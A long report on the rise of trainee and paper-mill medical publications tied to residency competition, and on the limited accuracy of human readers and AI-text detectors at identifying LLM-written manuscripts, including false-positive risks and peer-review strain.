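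There is a good argument for letting applicants compete through research. The Sheriff of Sodium concedes that they will always compete somehow, and that research sometimes changes medicine, while a few extra exam points never have. Jay McLean was a medical student hoping for a surgical place at Johns Hopkins when he found the substance now called heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. He published the finding in 1916 and got the place.

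Students at schools without laboratories or a neurosurgery department have fewer projects to join, and those who choose a specialty late have less time, so some take an extra year for research, unpaid or poorly paid. Professors benefit because students often do the work without pay. According to The Sheriff of Sodium, about 15% of medical students' articles in 2022 appeared in journals that require a fee, up from 3–4% in 2012.

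### Does the race explain AI-written papers?

Competition for publications gives applicants a motive to use AI, but nobody has measured how many of their papers an LLM wrote. The closest evidence comes from TriNetX and CDC WONDER, two of the datasets whose use has surged.

TriNetX is a commercial platform that lets users build two groups of patients from hospital records and compare them on screen. In June 2026 the journalist Frederik Joelving reported in *Science* that most TriNetX papers come from US medical schools, often with a doctor in training as lead author (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Avoiding GIGO Medical Research*). Nearly 2,700 publications mentioned the platform in their title or abstract in 2025, up from 33 five years earlier. More than 2,100 had already appeared in 2026 before the middle of the year.

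These papers are clearly linked to residency applications, but only weakly to AI. Joelving's sources suspect that AI helps the authors but did not test this, and the platform does the statistics without an LLM. Users do not normally see patient records. Three researchers in Cleveland, one of whom had used the platform for his own papers, describe the problem in Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026). The company keeps its analysis code secret, and because hospitals keep adding records, even the original authors may be unable to repeat their result.

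The errors are often basic. Immortal-time bias, for example, can arise when a researcher compares heart-attack patients who later started a drug with patients who never did. Anyone who died before starting the drug counts as untreated, so the drug seems to save lives even if it does nothing. Joshua Wang, a neuroscientist in Taipei who trains TriNetX users, found a paper in which physicians at three leading US medical schools said they had corrected for this bias within TriNetX, which has no tool for doing so.

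Medical schools defend the practice as training. UCR School of Medicine (2025), at the University of California, Riverside, teaches TriNetX in a bootcamp and a required course because small teams of students can use it to study large numbers of patients without a grant, which is an advantage for schools with few laboratories. At Wang's hospital, researchers must take an hour of his training before getting access, and he spends much of it showing them how easily the platform produces impressive but meaningless results.

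The papers based on CDC WONDER, the US death records, look more like mass production. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, counted 88 publications in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors rose from two to eight, and one paper had 31, although the analyses were simple and used free data. Before 2023, 0.7% of US authors in this literature had published with someone from India or Pakistan. Since then, 52.7% have published with someone from Pakistan alone.

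Maupin and colleagues also read 40 of the papers, picked at random. All 40 followed the same template and had nearly identical paragraphs on their limitations, although the author lists were completely different. The researchers think the demand may come from junior doctors seeking visas or training places, perhaps through courses that end with a paper made from a template. They didn't ask any authors why they wrote the papers or measure AI use, and they accept that some of the collaborations may be genuine.

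Other evidence limits how much US residency selection can explain. Authors based in China wrote most of the formulaic NHANES papers, and few of them are likely to be competing for American training places. Student authorship also began growing early. In *The Bibliometric Evolution of Neurosurgery Publications From 1977 to 2023*, Covell, Maroufi and colleagues (2025) studied the journal *Neurosurgery* and used a bachelor's degree as a sign that an author was still a medical student. By this measure, students made up 0.6% of first authors in 1990 and 12.5% in 2023. The average number of authors per paper rose from 2.4 in 1977 to 8.0 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

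The race therefore explains why trainees want so many small papers, and it would have produced many of them without AI.

### Are the students' papers any good?

Two analyses from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the influence of trainees' research. In one, Hausner and colleagues compared 1,443 PubMed articles by medical students with 5,365 by residents, all published between 2003 and 2023. They used the relative citation ratio, which measures how often other papers cite an article, adjusted for its field and age. The median paper funded by the US National Institutes of Health scores 1.0. The median was 0.47 for students' papers and 0.28 for residents'. Hausner and colleagues conclude that students contribute research of real influence.

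The difference comes mostly from the types of papers each group published. Case reports, which are rarely cited (median 0.14), made up 65% of the residents' papers but only 31% of the students'. Without case reports, the medians were 0.98 and 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 36% of the students' papers were narrative reviews, so two-thirds of their papers were types that need no new data from a group of patients.

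Citations are also a poor guide to quality here, because meta-analyses scored highest, with a median of 2.45, and paper mills can produce them on demand. The study ends in 2023, too early to show much about AI or the Step 1 change.

Critics of student research, including Hilvert and colleagues, still often write that 59% of students' papers are never cited. That figure comes from papers published between 1980 and 2010. In a newer set of papers, only about one in ten had no citations, although The Sheriff of Sodium puts the share at around a quarter.

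Do No Harm, an advocacy group that campaigns against diversity programmes in medicine, published a much harsher report in July 2026. According to The Center Square, a news service, the group counted no more than 17 student papers a year between 2000 and 2006, 411 in 2014, 932 in 2022 and 735 in 2025. It blames the increase on medical schools dropping letter grades, which left students looking for other ways to stand out. It concludes that quality has fallen as volume has grown.

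The argument about incentives is close to the one Hilvert and colleagues make. The evidence of declining quality that The Center Square reports is weak. It is largely a count of "woke" words, such as "equity", "race" and "disparities", which appeared in 6% of titles or abstracts from 2000 to 2013 and 21% from 2021 to 2025. These words don't measure quality, since a paper on racial differences in death rates can be good or bad. Some of the increase may not be political, because "disparities" is one of the two words that became most common in the template titles on CDC WONDER data.

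The yearly counts also need to be read with care. The number rose from 135 in 2013 to 411 in 2014, at about the time PubMed started to record every author's affiliation instead of only the first author's. Do No Harm warns that PubMed may not yet list all the papers from 2025. Hausner and colleagues used a search that found only authors who call themselves students in the affiliation line. They counted about 150 papers in 2023, a sixth of Do No Harm's figure for 2022. Neither total can be close to complete, since thousands of applicants report publications every year.

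### False entries and authorship for sale

Some applicants misrepresent their publications. *Preventing Publication Misrepresentation Among Residency and Fellowship Applicants* (2017) describes three forms of this: claiming a nonexistent article, claiming authorship of someone else's article, and moving one's name up the author list. Researchers had already documented such cases for two decades, so LLMs did not create the problem. The Sheriff of Sodium cites a meta-analysis in which 20% of orthopaedic surgery applicants misrepresented their publications. A missing paper is not always a lie, because some students list a manuscript they have submitted and then abandon it after a rejection.

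Other applicants pay to have their names on papers that do exist. Foreign doctors are the main customers. About 12,000 of them apply for US training each year and have to stand out against local graduates, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Training that borders on misconduct*, which summarises another of Joelving's investigations for *Science*. He found at least 24 companies that offer authorship as part of a course. One in Atlanta charged $1,000 for up to 15 hours of remote work over a few weeks, and advertised that participants could be named on three conference abstracts. For another $600 they could get two more abstracts and two articles in journals indexed in PubMed. Its founder, who did not work at a hospital or university, was an author of 163 publications in 2023. He denies selling authorship and says all his clients contributed.

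*A new breed of paper mill targeting international medical graduates* (Richardson, 2024) describes a Californian company whose package included one paper as first author, four as a middle author, a letter of recommendation and the right to list the company as an affiliation for two years. The company promoted the package by claiming that few applicants have a published meta-analysis. Cruder sellers advertise places on author lists in WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where the first place costs the most, according to Doximity.

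The work these companies produce can be very poor even when they don't invent data. In 2022 the founder of a Houston company and several young foreign doctors published a paper which concluded that e-cigarette users have strokes earlier than smokers do. They claimed to have data on 266,058 participants in NHANES between 2015 and 2018, but the survey covers only about 20,000 people in four years. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025, and Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that the group had a second e-cigarette paper retracted over concerns about data and authorship.

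Many of the papers on Richardson's list date from 2019 to 2022, so this trade too is older than ChatGPT. LLMs probably make it more profitable, since the companies have less to write. Demand is unlikely to fall soon, because in 2026 fewer training places went to foreign doctors who are not US citizens, with the largest drop among those who need a visa. Richardson blames the companies and the system more than the customers, whom he regards as victims.

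Known fraud of this kind involves a small part of American research. Journals have retracted just over 140 papers with a US co-author because of evidence of organised fraud, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Paper Chase* (2025). But retractions come long after publication, and the conference abstracts that applicants list get less scrutiny than articles.

### Hospital doctors and faculty

Doctors still need publications after they find a training place. Hausner and colleagues note that the body that accredits US residencies requires residents to take part in scholarly activity on top of their clinical work. A resident can meet such a requirement with a case report, and most papers in Hausner and colleagues' resident group were case reports.

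In China, hospitals have long considered publications when promoting doctors, including those who mainly treat patients. In 2020 the ministries of education and of science told institutions to stop relying on paper counts and to stop paying cash bonuses for papers. The surge in formulaic NHANES papers by Chinese authors came afterwards, which suggests that a central order does not quickly change what local promotion committees reward. It doesn't prove that the instruction failed, since the number might have grown even faster without it. In 2025 Li Tang, an expert on research policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, still blamed perverse incentives and inflated metrics, in an article reposted as Really Duck Soup's *Scientific fraud has become industry* (2025).

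China has also moved against the sellers and buyers. Its supreme court said that companies selling fake or low-quality papers should be punished. Months later, an agency in Nanjing was still emailing journal editors abroad to offer them $500 to $1,000 for each manuscript they accepted, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Article broker’ in China trying to hook journal editors*. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (July 2026) listed a report on 28 misconduct cases in China. An influential Chinese journal ranking closed the same year, and academics did not know what would replace it. Institutions use such rankings to decide which papers count most, so the closure could weaken the incentive to publish in particular journals. Prosecutions make cheating riskier, but they do not change the promotion rules that require some doctors to publish.

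### Changing what counts

The first national reform in the United States took effect in the application season that began in 2026, when ERAS replaced its Publications section with one called Scholarly Work, described in the AAMC's *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS Application Season*. Applicants can mark up to three entries as most meaningful, and the form shows where they were first author. They can also group related entries, which would let a director see that a poster, an abstract and a paper all came from one project. Blythe Jonas of the AAMC said directors report that the quality of the work and how well an applicant understands it often matter more than the amount.

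The number of entries is still unlimited, however, so a director can compare totals, and an applicant gains by filling the rest of the list after choosing three. The section also accepts work that has been submitted but not accepted by a journal, so an applicant can list a hastily generated manuscript before any editor has read it. Programmes will first use the new form to choose applicants in the Match of March 2027, so there are no results yet.

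The new section accepts only conference presentations and research submitted for peer review, so opinion articles and policy proposals must go elsewhere on the form. Some AMA members fear that this will make research count even more. John Andrews, a former paediatrics programme director at the AMA, expects students to pursue whatever gets measured, whether or not it interests them.

Several critics want to limit the number of entries. The Sheriff of Sodium proposes three to five, each with a link to the full text, so that a director can check a claim with one click. Do No Harm also supports a limit, though it disagrees with most academic reformers on other matters. In the model above, a limit stops applicants from competing on numbers, because papers beyond the limit no longer improve anyone's chances. Applicants with a PhD would lose some credit for a long record, but they could explain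 their record at interview.

Hilvert and colleagues warn that a limit on research items might lead applicants to email their full CVs to programmes, as they already do with extra letters and updates. Well-connected applicants would benefit most. A limit might also move competition to whatever can still be counted. After ERAS limited applicants to ten experiences, they gave more of those places to research and reported more research items, which had no limit. This evidence is weak because the Step 1 change happened at nearly the same time.

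Another proposal is to score each item for quality. The Arms Race Control Score, which researchers are testing in neurosurgery, gives points for the type of publication, the applicant's place among the authors and the paper's impact, so a poster would count for less than a paper. But it gives a laboratory study that took years the same weight as a clinical one, and Hilvert and colleagues concede that students may aim for whatever scores well. A score that favoured highly cited types of paper would reward meta-analyses, which an author can produce from a computer.

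Asking applicants to explain their work makes cheating harder. Dyess and colleagues found that neurosurgery directors already judge research partly by how well an applicant can discuss it, and a student who bought a place on a paper or let a chatbot write it may struggle with detailed questions. But programmes can only question the applicants they interview, and some choose whom to interview by their publication lists.

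Reformers would have a stronger case if they knew how well publications predict an applicant's later performance. Hilvert and colleagues want neurosurgeons to follow applicants through training and check whether early papers are associated with better clinical work, exam results or later research. The AMA says there is limited evidence that student research predicts clinical performance, and one study of internal medicine residents found no correlation between the two. In a Mayo Clinic study, by contrast, applicants who did better on a simulated test of surgical skills received higher ratings for operating at the end of their first year.

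## Can editors tell whether a manuscript was written by AI?

A journal editor usually has only the manuscript to judge from, whereas a programme director can question an applicant about a paper at interview. Some editors rely on their own ability to recognise chatbot prose. Others use an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on abstracts because they are short and easy to collect.

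### What human readers can recognise

In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs each write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies, working from the body of each paper. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, 15 original and 45 AI-written, without knowing which was which. They labelled 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones as AI-written, so their judgements were somewhat informative but far too unreliable to act on. Urologists who felt confident were no more likely to be right, and the eight agreed with each other no more often than they would have by guessing.

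The urologists recognised 56.8% of the abstracts by GPT-5.5, 50.9% of those by Gemini 3 Flash and 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.5 abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, which may have made them seem mechanical. When the urologists explained a suspicion, they mostly mentioned generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail, but an abstract written by a busy surgeon can have both faults too.

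The human abstracts in this test dated from 2025 and 2026, when about half or more of all abstracts had some LLM help, according to the marker-word estimates. A urologist who called one of them AI-written may therefore have been partly right. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, avoided this problem by using the introductions of 30 medical simulation papers that predate ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o make four more versions of each: lightly corrected, heavily edited, written from a list of the authors' points, and written from the title alone. Five researchers in the field tried to identify which of the five kinds they were reading. They were right 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

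The readers judged each kind of introduction 30 times. They called the human introductions entirely AI-written 13 times, but the ones GPT-4o had written from a title only 3 times. These numbers are small, but they suggest that readers can mistake honest authors' work for AI writing more often than they recognize a chatbot's.

Other tests have given mixed results. In a 2023 study that Hack and colleagues cite, readers recognised 68% of abstracts written by an early version of ChatGPT. In a 2026 test, 20 ear, nose and throat clinicians were right 44.7% of the time, and more often mistook human abstracts for AI ones than the reverse. Editors do not seem to do better. For *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*, Silva, Khera and colleagues (2024) asked 38 editorial board members of the journal *Stroke* to judge 34 essays, 22 by people and 12 by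 LLMs. The board members identified the author type correctly half the time.

ENTtoday's *Can peer reviewers and editors reliably detect AI-generated manuscripts in scientific publishing?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which most reviewers could not tell that GPT-4o had written the entire paper, even though a whole manuscript gives readers more evidence than an abstract.

### How detectors work

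Detectors have two main designs. The first measures how predictable a text is. An LLM gives every possible next word a probability, and a detector can use an LLM to look up how probable each word in a finished text was, given the words before it. AI text tends to consist of probable words, because LLMs are built to favour them. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

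perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If each of four words has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely words each time. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.025, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. The lower the perplexity, the more the text looks like AI writing. Some detectors also measure how much sentence length varies, since it usually varies more in people's writing than in LLMs'. Some newer versions compare the probabilities that two models give to the same text.

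The second design is a classifier. Its developers train a model on many texts labelled as human or AI, much as Scancar and colleagues trained theirs on paper-mill products. The model learns which features distinguish the two, so even its developers may not know which ones it uses.

Neither design measures authorship directly. Doğan and Doğan (2026), in *From the Turing Test to AI detectors*, point out that detectors measure surface features of the language, not its meaning.

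### Predictable human prose

People can write predictable prose too, especially in medicine, where many sentences follow a fixed pattern. Authors writing in a second language also tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. A commercial editing company handled the manuscripts between 2018 and 2022, so nearly all of them must be human work. The company's native-speaking editors had corrected each one, which let the researchers compare two versions with the same author and content. The table gives the results for five of the detectors.

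| Detector | Design | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Simple predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Refined predictability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Refined predictability | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All four simple predictability detectors flagged at least 99.8% of the originals. This is probably due partly to the settings, because Park and colleagues used each detector as its developers released it, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer flags. It is harder to explain why the same human corrections made a manuscript look more like AI to some detectors and less like AI to others, when no AI had written either version.

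The test had no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not show how much worse non-native writers fare. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which detectors mistook non-native writers' English for AI text more often than native speakers' English.

A detector that flags almost nothing will have few false positives, so this table alone doesn't show that Binoculars is a good detector. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. When Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and an early OpenAI detector were set to flag 1% of the human abstracts, each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every LLM version.

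### New models and old detectors

Classifiers do much better when they are trained on text from the LLM version they have to judge. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own on the rewritten abstracts, again with a false positive rate of 1%. Classifiers trained on the same version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. But a journal receives text from a new model before anyone has collected examples of it. When the researchers trained classifiers only on a company's earlier versions, they caught more than 85% of the rewrites in 18 of 20 cases, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

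These two models differed more from their predecessors in vocabulary than any others in the test, and a classifier that has learned the words one model overuses will miss a model that overuses different ones. Classifiers trained on the three latest OpenAI versions also missed text from an older model, catching at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Journals therefore can't simply update a detector for the newest model, because they still receive text written with older ones.

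A journal could try to detect text from every model at once. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this by running 23 classifiers, one for each LLM version, and flagging an abstract if any of them did. If each classifier had wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts, independently of the others, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Their mistakes partly overlapped, so the actual rate was 11.9%. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

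Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, the commercial detector used for several results in earlier sections. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%). It labelled 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones. In the health sciences it missed 45.2% of rewrites, more than in any other field. A Pangram flag is therefore strong evidence that an LLM produced the wording, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a human did. This means the AI shares that She found in biomedical journals with Pangram are more likely to be too low than too high. However, Nakajima and Mizuno tested only published abstracts from one journal, and rough drafts might produce more false positives.

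Tests of the same product also disagree. Cheng and colleagues dropped the detector GPTZero after a pilot with five papers because it often mistook human writing for AI. But in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) found that it mistook none of 72 human abstracts for AI. Another popular tool, ZeroGPT, wrongly flagged 17% of Pratama's human abstracts and missed 45% of the AI ones. In Cheng's test, ZeroGPT separated the two kinds well, with average AI scores of 6.5 out of 100 for human introductions and 92.5 for those GPT-4o had written from a title.

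Differences in text length, subject and LLM could all contribute to this. Developers also keep changing their products. Nakajima and Mizuno tested a version that Pangram retired on 30 September 2026, before their paper came out. An editor therefore can't assume that a published accuracy figure applies to the current product or the latest LLM. Detectors of every kind also become much less accurate when someone has edited the generated text.

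### What a flag is worth

How often a flag is correct depends on the detector and on the share of submissions that are AI-generated. Suppose a journal gets 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are AI-generated, and its detector catches 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags 9 of the 900 human-written papers, so 9 of its 99 flags are wrong. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human-written papers, and a third of its flags are wrong. The table also includes a journal that receives only 10 AI-generated papers.

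| Generated papers per 1,000 | False positive rate | Generated papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

An editor who uses several detectors will get more false positives if she acts on any single flag. In Pratama's test of three detectors, 44% of the human-written abstracts got a flag from at least one, but only 4% got flags from two or more.

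*An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025) describes how the journal PRiMER, published by the US Society of Teachers of Family Medicine, used AI detector results as a reason to investigate a letter further. The letter, received in summer 2025, criticised a paper that PRiMER had published a few weeks earlier. The editor-in-chief noticed that the letter was unusually harsh and listed limitations that the paper had already acknowledged. The letter's authors had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. Three detectors, including GPTZero and ZeroGPT, gave the letter AI scores between 46% and 100%.

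Scores that far apart would be a poor basis for an accusation, and a signed denial can be honest. The editors then checked the authors' profiles on ORCID, where researchers list their publications, and found nearly 100 highly critical letters on a wide range of fields and research methods. The letters are much stronger evidence than the scores, because few people have the expertise to write so many critiques on such varied subjects.

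### A correct flag on a good paper

The calculation above assumes that honest authors write without AI, and most no longer do. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors treat honest help with language. It used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had an LLM either improve each abstract or write a new one from the article. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram flagged 97% of the newly written abstracts and GPTZero about 85%, but the gap is too small for an editor to tell from a flag whether an LLM improved an abstract or wrote it.

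The LLM's instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so authors who use an LLM only to fix their spelling would presumably trigger fewer flags. Neither detector flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–2015. The problem is therefore that many honest papers now contain the AI wording these detectors recognise.

In the example of 1,000 submissions, suppose half of the 900 honest authors used an LLM to improve their text, and the detector flags 38% of those papers, GPTZero's lowest rate. It would flag 171 honest papers and 90 generated ones. Each flag would be correct, because an LLM had worked on every flagged text, but about two-thirds of the flagged papers would be honest, and some of those would be good.

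Polished writing doesn't help editors much either. In a *Science* study of preprints posted up to June 2024, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors' output rose after they started using LLMs, compared with similar authors who did not. The increase was 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. More productive people may also adopt new tools sooner, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that LLMs caused all of the rise.

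They then scored the complexity of each text by the length of its sentences and words, and checked which preprints since 2023 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no detectable LLM help, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

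Publication is only a rough measure of quality. The method also probably misses authors who revise an LLM's text thoroughly, so the reversal may mainly apply to those who leave it unchanged. But it means that an editor who takes elaborate language as a sign of careful research will now often be wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on famous names and institutions, which would hurt researchers at lesser-known institutions, including some of those LLMs have helped most.

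### Clues that authors leave by accident

Authors sometimes paste in a chatbot's reply without removing its opening remark, such as "Here is a rewritten version:". This is close to proof that an LLM produced the passage, but it is rare. Nakajima and Mizuno found opening or closing remarks in only 349 of 91,953 rewrites (0.4%). They had asked for the abstract and nothing else, so the rate may be higher in ordinary use. Still, any author who rereads the text will delete these remarks.

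Odd wording used to be a useful sign. Retraction Watch describes a paper on coronary artery plaques that contained "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure and "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance. These "tortured phrases" come from swapping words for synonyms to get past plagiarism checks. The paper dates from February 2022, before ChatGPT, and the journal later corrected its retraction notice, apparently because it had overlooked that these phrases are older than LLMs. A chatbot can reword a paragraph fluently, so tortured phrases now point mostly to older software. Marker words have also become less useful, since authors learned to avoid the best-known ones.

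A false reference is the most useful of these clues, because a person can check it without special tools. According to Retraction Watch, Jessica Waite, a librarian at an English hospital, became suspicious when a colleague could not find two articles cited in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. She looked in the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different ones. But false references do not reliably show that a paper came from a paper mill or a careless student. Three editors of an education journal wrote an editorial in which at least 9 of the 31 references were nonexistent or wrong. The publisher retracted it after the editors could not explain the errors.

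False references are also becoming a less reliable clue. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al., April 2026) compared six AI systems that write complete medical manuscripts, using three research tasks based on NHANES data. Between 2.9% and 36.8% of the references were false, depending on the system. The researchers then added an automatic step in which AI agents checked the best system's references and fixed the bad ones. Its reference score rose from 40.0 to 90.9, and its total score rose from 68.9 to 81.8, although this step dealt only with references.

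A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers publicly review preprints, pointed out that the repair step checks only whether a reference exists, not whether the cited paper supports the claim. The reviewer also recalculated the lowest rate from the counts in the preprint, 2 bad references out of 49, and got 4.1% instead of 2.9%. At either rate, an editor who only looks up references would find little wrong with a repaired manuscript.

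Tools that search the web can also avoid false references. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of chatbots' answers to surgical questions, found that Perplexity Research gave an average of 38.5 references per answer, none of them false. But *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that the standard version of Perplexity and every other chatbot tested except OpenEvidence cited some papers that do not exist. For now, looking up references takes little effort and still catches careless authors.

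### The harm of wrong accusations

When editors miss an AI-written paper, it wastes reviewers' and readers' time. An author who is wrongly accused can lose a publication, and the editor may report the accusation to the author's employer. Many journals treat undeclared AI use as a breach of their rules, so accusing an author who truthfully declared none is, in effect, also accusing them of lying.

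It is very hard for an author to prove that she did not use a chatbot. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's own explanation of the work before drawing any conclusion from a detector. An author whose writing program saves earlier versions can show how the text developed, but one who wrote offline, or whose co-author pasted in the final text, may have no such record.

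Non-native English writers run a higher risk of having their work labelled AI-written because they have more reason to ask an LLM for help. Pratama had two LLMs improve the readability of 72 human-written abstracts, half of them by authors in non-English-speaking countries. GPTZero labelled 18 (25%) of the improved abstracts by these authors as entirely AI-written, compared with 8 (11%) of those by authors in English-speaking countries. These counts are small, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. GPTZero was the most accurate of the three tools on unassisted text, so choosing the best detector does not remove the problem.

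Institutions already act on such scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen all submissions to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of roughly 970 (18.4%) without review. At the false positive rate they measured, Pangram would have wrongly flagged fewer than one of these submissions on average if all of them had been written without an LLM. But this rate doesn't measure how many of the 178 rejected papers came from people who had done the thinking themselves and used an LLM for the wording.

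Suspicion of AI use can harm authors even when no detector is involved. The editors in the *Stroke* contest gave the AI essays higher marks for composition, but were strongly biased against any essay they believed to be AI-written. An author who is wrongly suspected may therefore get a worse review without hearing why. In *The great AI witch hunt* (2024), 17 experienced reviewers for conferences on human-computer interaction also had trouble telling human writing from AI-assisted writing.

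Brandon Yates, a composer, published a paper on theoretical physics and came under public scrutiny for not declaring his use of AI. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026), Yates writes that the submission form had no field for declaring it and that he did not know the rules. The suspicion that he had used AI was correct, but by his account the dispute was about who he was and never about whether the physics was right.

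### Checks that do not depend on the wording

An editor can avoid many of these problems by checking the research instead of the prose. The best check depends on the type of paper.

The editors of *Anaesthesia* found many suspect clinical trials by checking individual patient records, which can contain copied patients or values that no real person could have. But a skilled statistician needs hours to examine the records, and privacy rules may limit what authors can share. LLMs can also produce records that look statistically plausible, so an editor with serious doubts may have to ask the hospital whether the patients exist.

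For a paper on a public dataset, a reviewer can download the same data and rerun the analysis. Sometimes a quick look at the dataset is enough to find an error, as with the retracted e-cigarette paper that claimed far more participants than NHANES has. But rerunning an analysis does not reveal how many other analyses the authors tried first.

Preregistration is meant to solve that problem. Researchers publish their question, main outcome and planned analysis in a dated register before they see the results, so a reader can compare the plan with the paper. This works well for clinical trials, because the results do not exist until patients have been treated. NHANES data are already public, so researchers can run the analysis before they register the plan, and a registration proves much less.

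For laboratory studies, editors can ask for the original image files and check them with forensic software, but even the best detector in the western blot test would have misjudged many images. The review *AI for scientific integrity* concludes that automated tools for finding statistical errors, false citations and manipulated images are promising but not yet accurate enough to rely on in academic assessment.

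| Check | What it can reveal | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patient records | Copied patients, impossible values | Carefully invented records, unless someone contacts the hospital |
| Rerunning an analysis of public data | Numbers the data cannot produce | One correct result picked from hundreds of tests |
| Preregistration | Outcomes or analyses changed after the results were known | Analyses of public data done first and registered later |
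| Original image files and forensic software | Copied or altered images | Good fakes, especially from new image generators |
| Searching for earlier papers on the same question | Redundant papers | A fabricated study on a new question |

The last check probably takes the least effort. Editors who searched their own archives for the exposure and the outcome could have caught dozens of the redundant NHANES papers that Maupin and colleagues found, whether or not an LLM had written them.

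## What does this do to reviewers, medical evidence and patients?

Checking a paper can mean searching for earlier papers, rerunning analyses and asking hospitals for patient records. Volunteers do much of this work, so bad papers waste their time even when editors reject them. Those that are published can also distort the reviews of medical evidence that doctors rely on, or turn up in a chatbot's answer to a medical question.

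### Reviewers and editors

The largest set of figures comes from ScholarOne, a system that many journals in all subjects, not just medicine, use to handle manuscripts. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 17% the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts in the first quarter of 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

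Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, thinks authors may be sending careless AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them. Honest researchers finding new outlets would produce the same pattern, and Dahl accepts that the data can't show which explanation is right. Part of the 81% is probably a statistical effect, because journals chosen for having had a quiet quarter tend to be busier afterwards.

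Desk rejections, in which editors reject a manuscript without review, rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, and the number per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%, so most of the extra manuscripts took up editors' time and were rejected.

Reviewers are also harder to find. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises a study by Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne. Invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, but the share accepted fell from 43% that year to 22% in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have accepted about as many as before, even though the pool of reviewers had grown by 54%. The average person in the pool therefore seems to accept roughly a third fewer invitations.

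Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. At 4.5 invitations per reviewer, that is about 18 days for each reviewer secured, though editors can shorten the delay by inviting several people at once. A nurse editor reports in American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* that colleagues at nursing journals complain of the same problem.

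AI can't be the only cause, because the number of papers was growing quickly before ChatGPT. *LLM tool use in manuscript review* cites a 47% rise in indexed articles between 2016 and 2022. Silverchair concludes that peer review still works, though unevenly and under growing strain.

Medical journals differ a good deal. *Overview of the Journal of Yeungnam Medical Science in 2025* (2026) reports that submissions to this Korean journal rose from 136 in 2022 to 417 in 2025, with nearly all of the increase coming from authors abroad. The acceptance rate fell from 46.3% to 16.5%, which means the journal accepted between 60 and 70 papers in both years but rejected nearly five times as many in 2025. Even so, it became faster, averaging 43 days from submission to publication.

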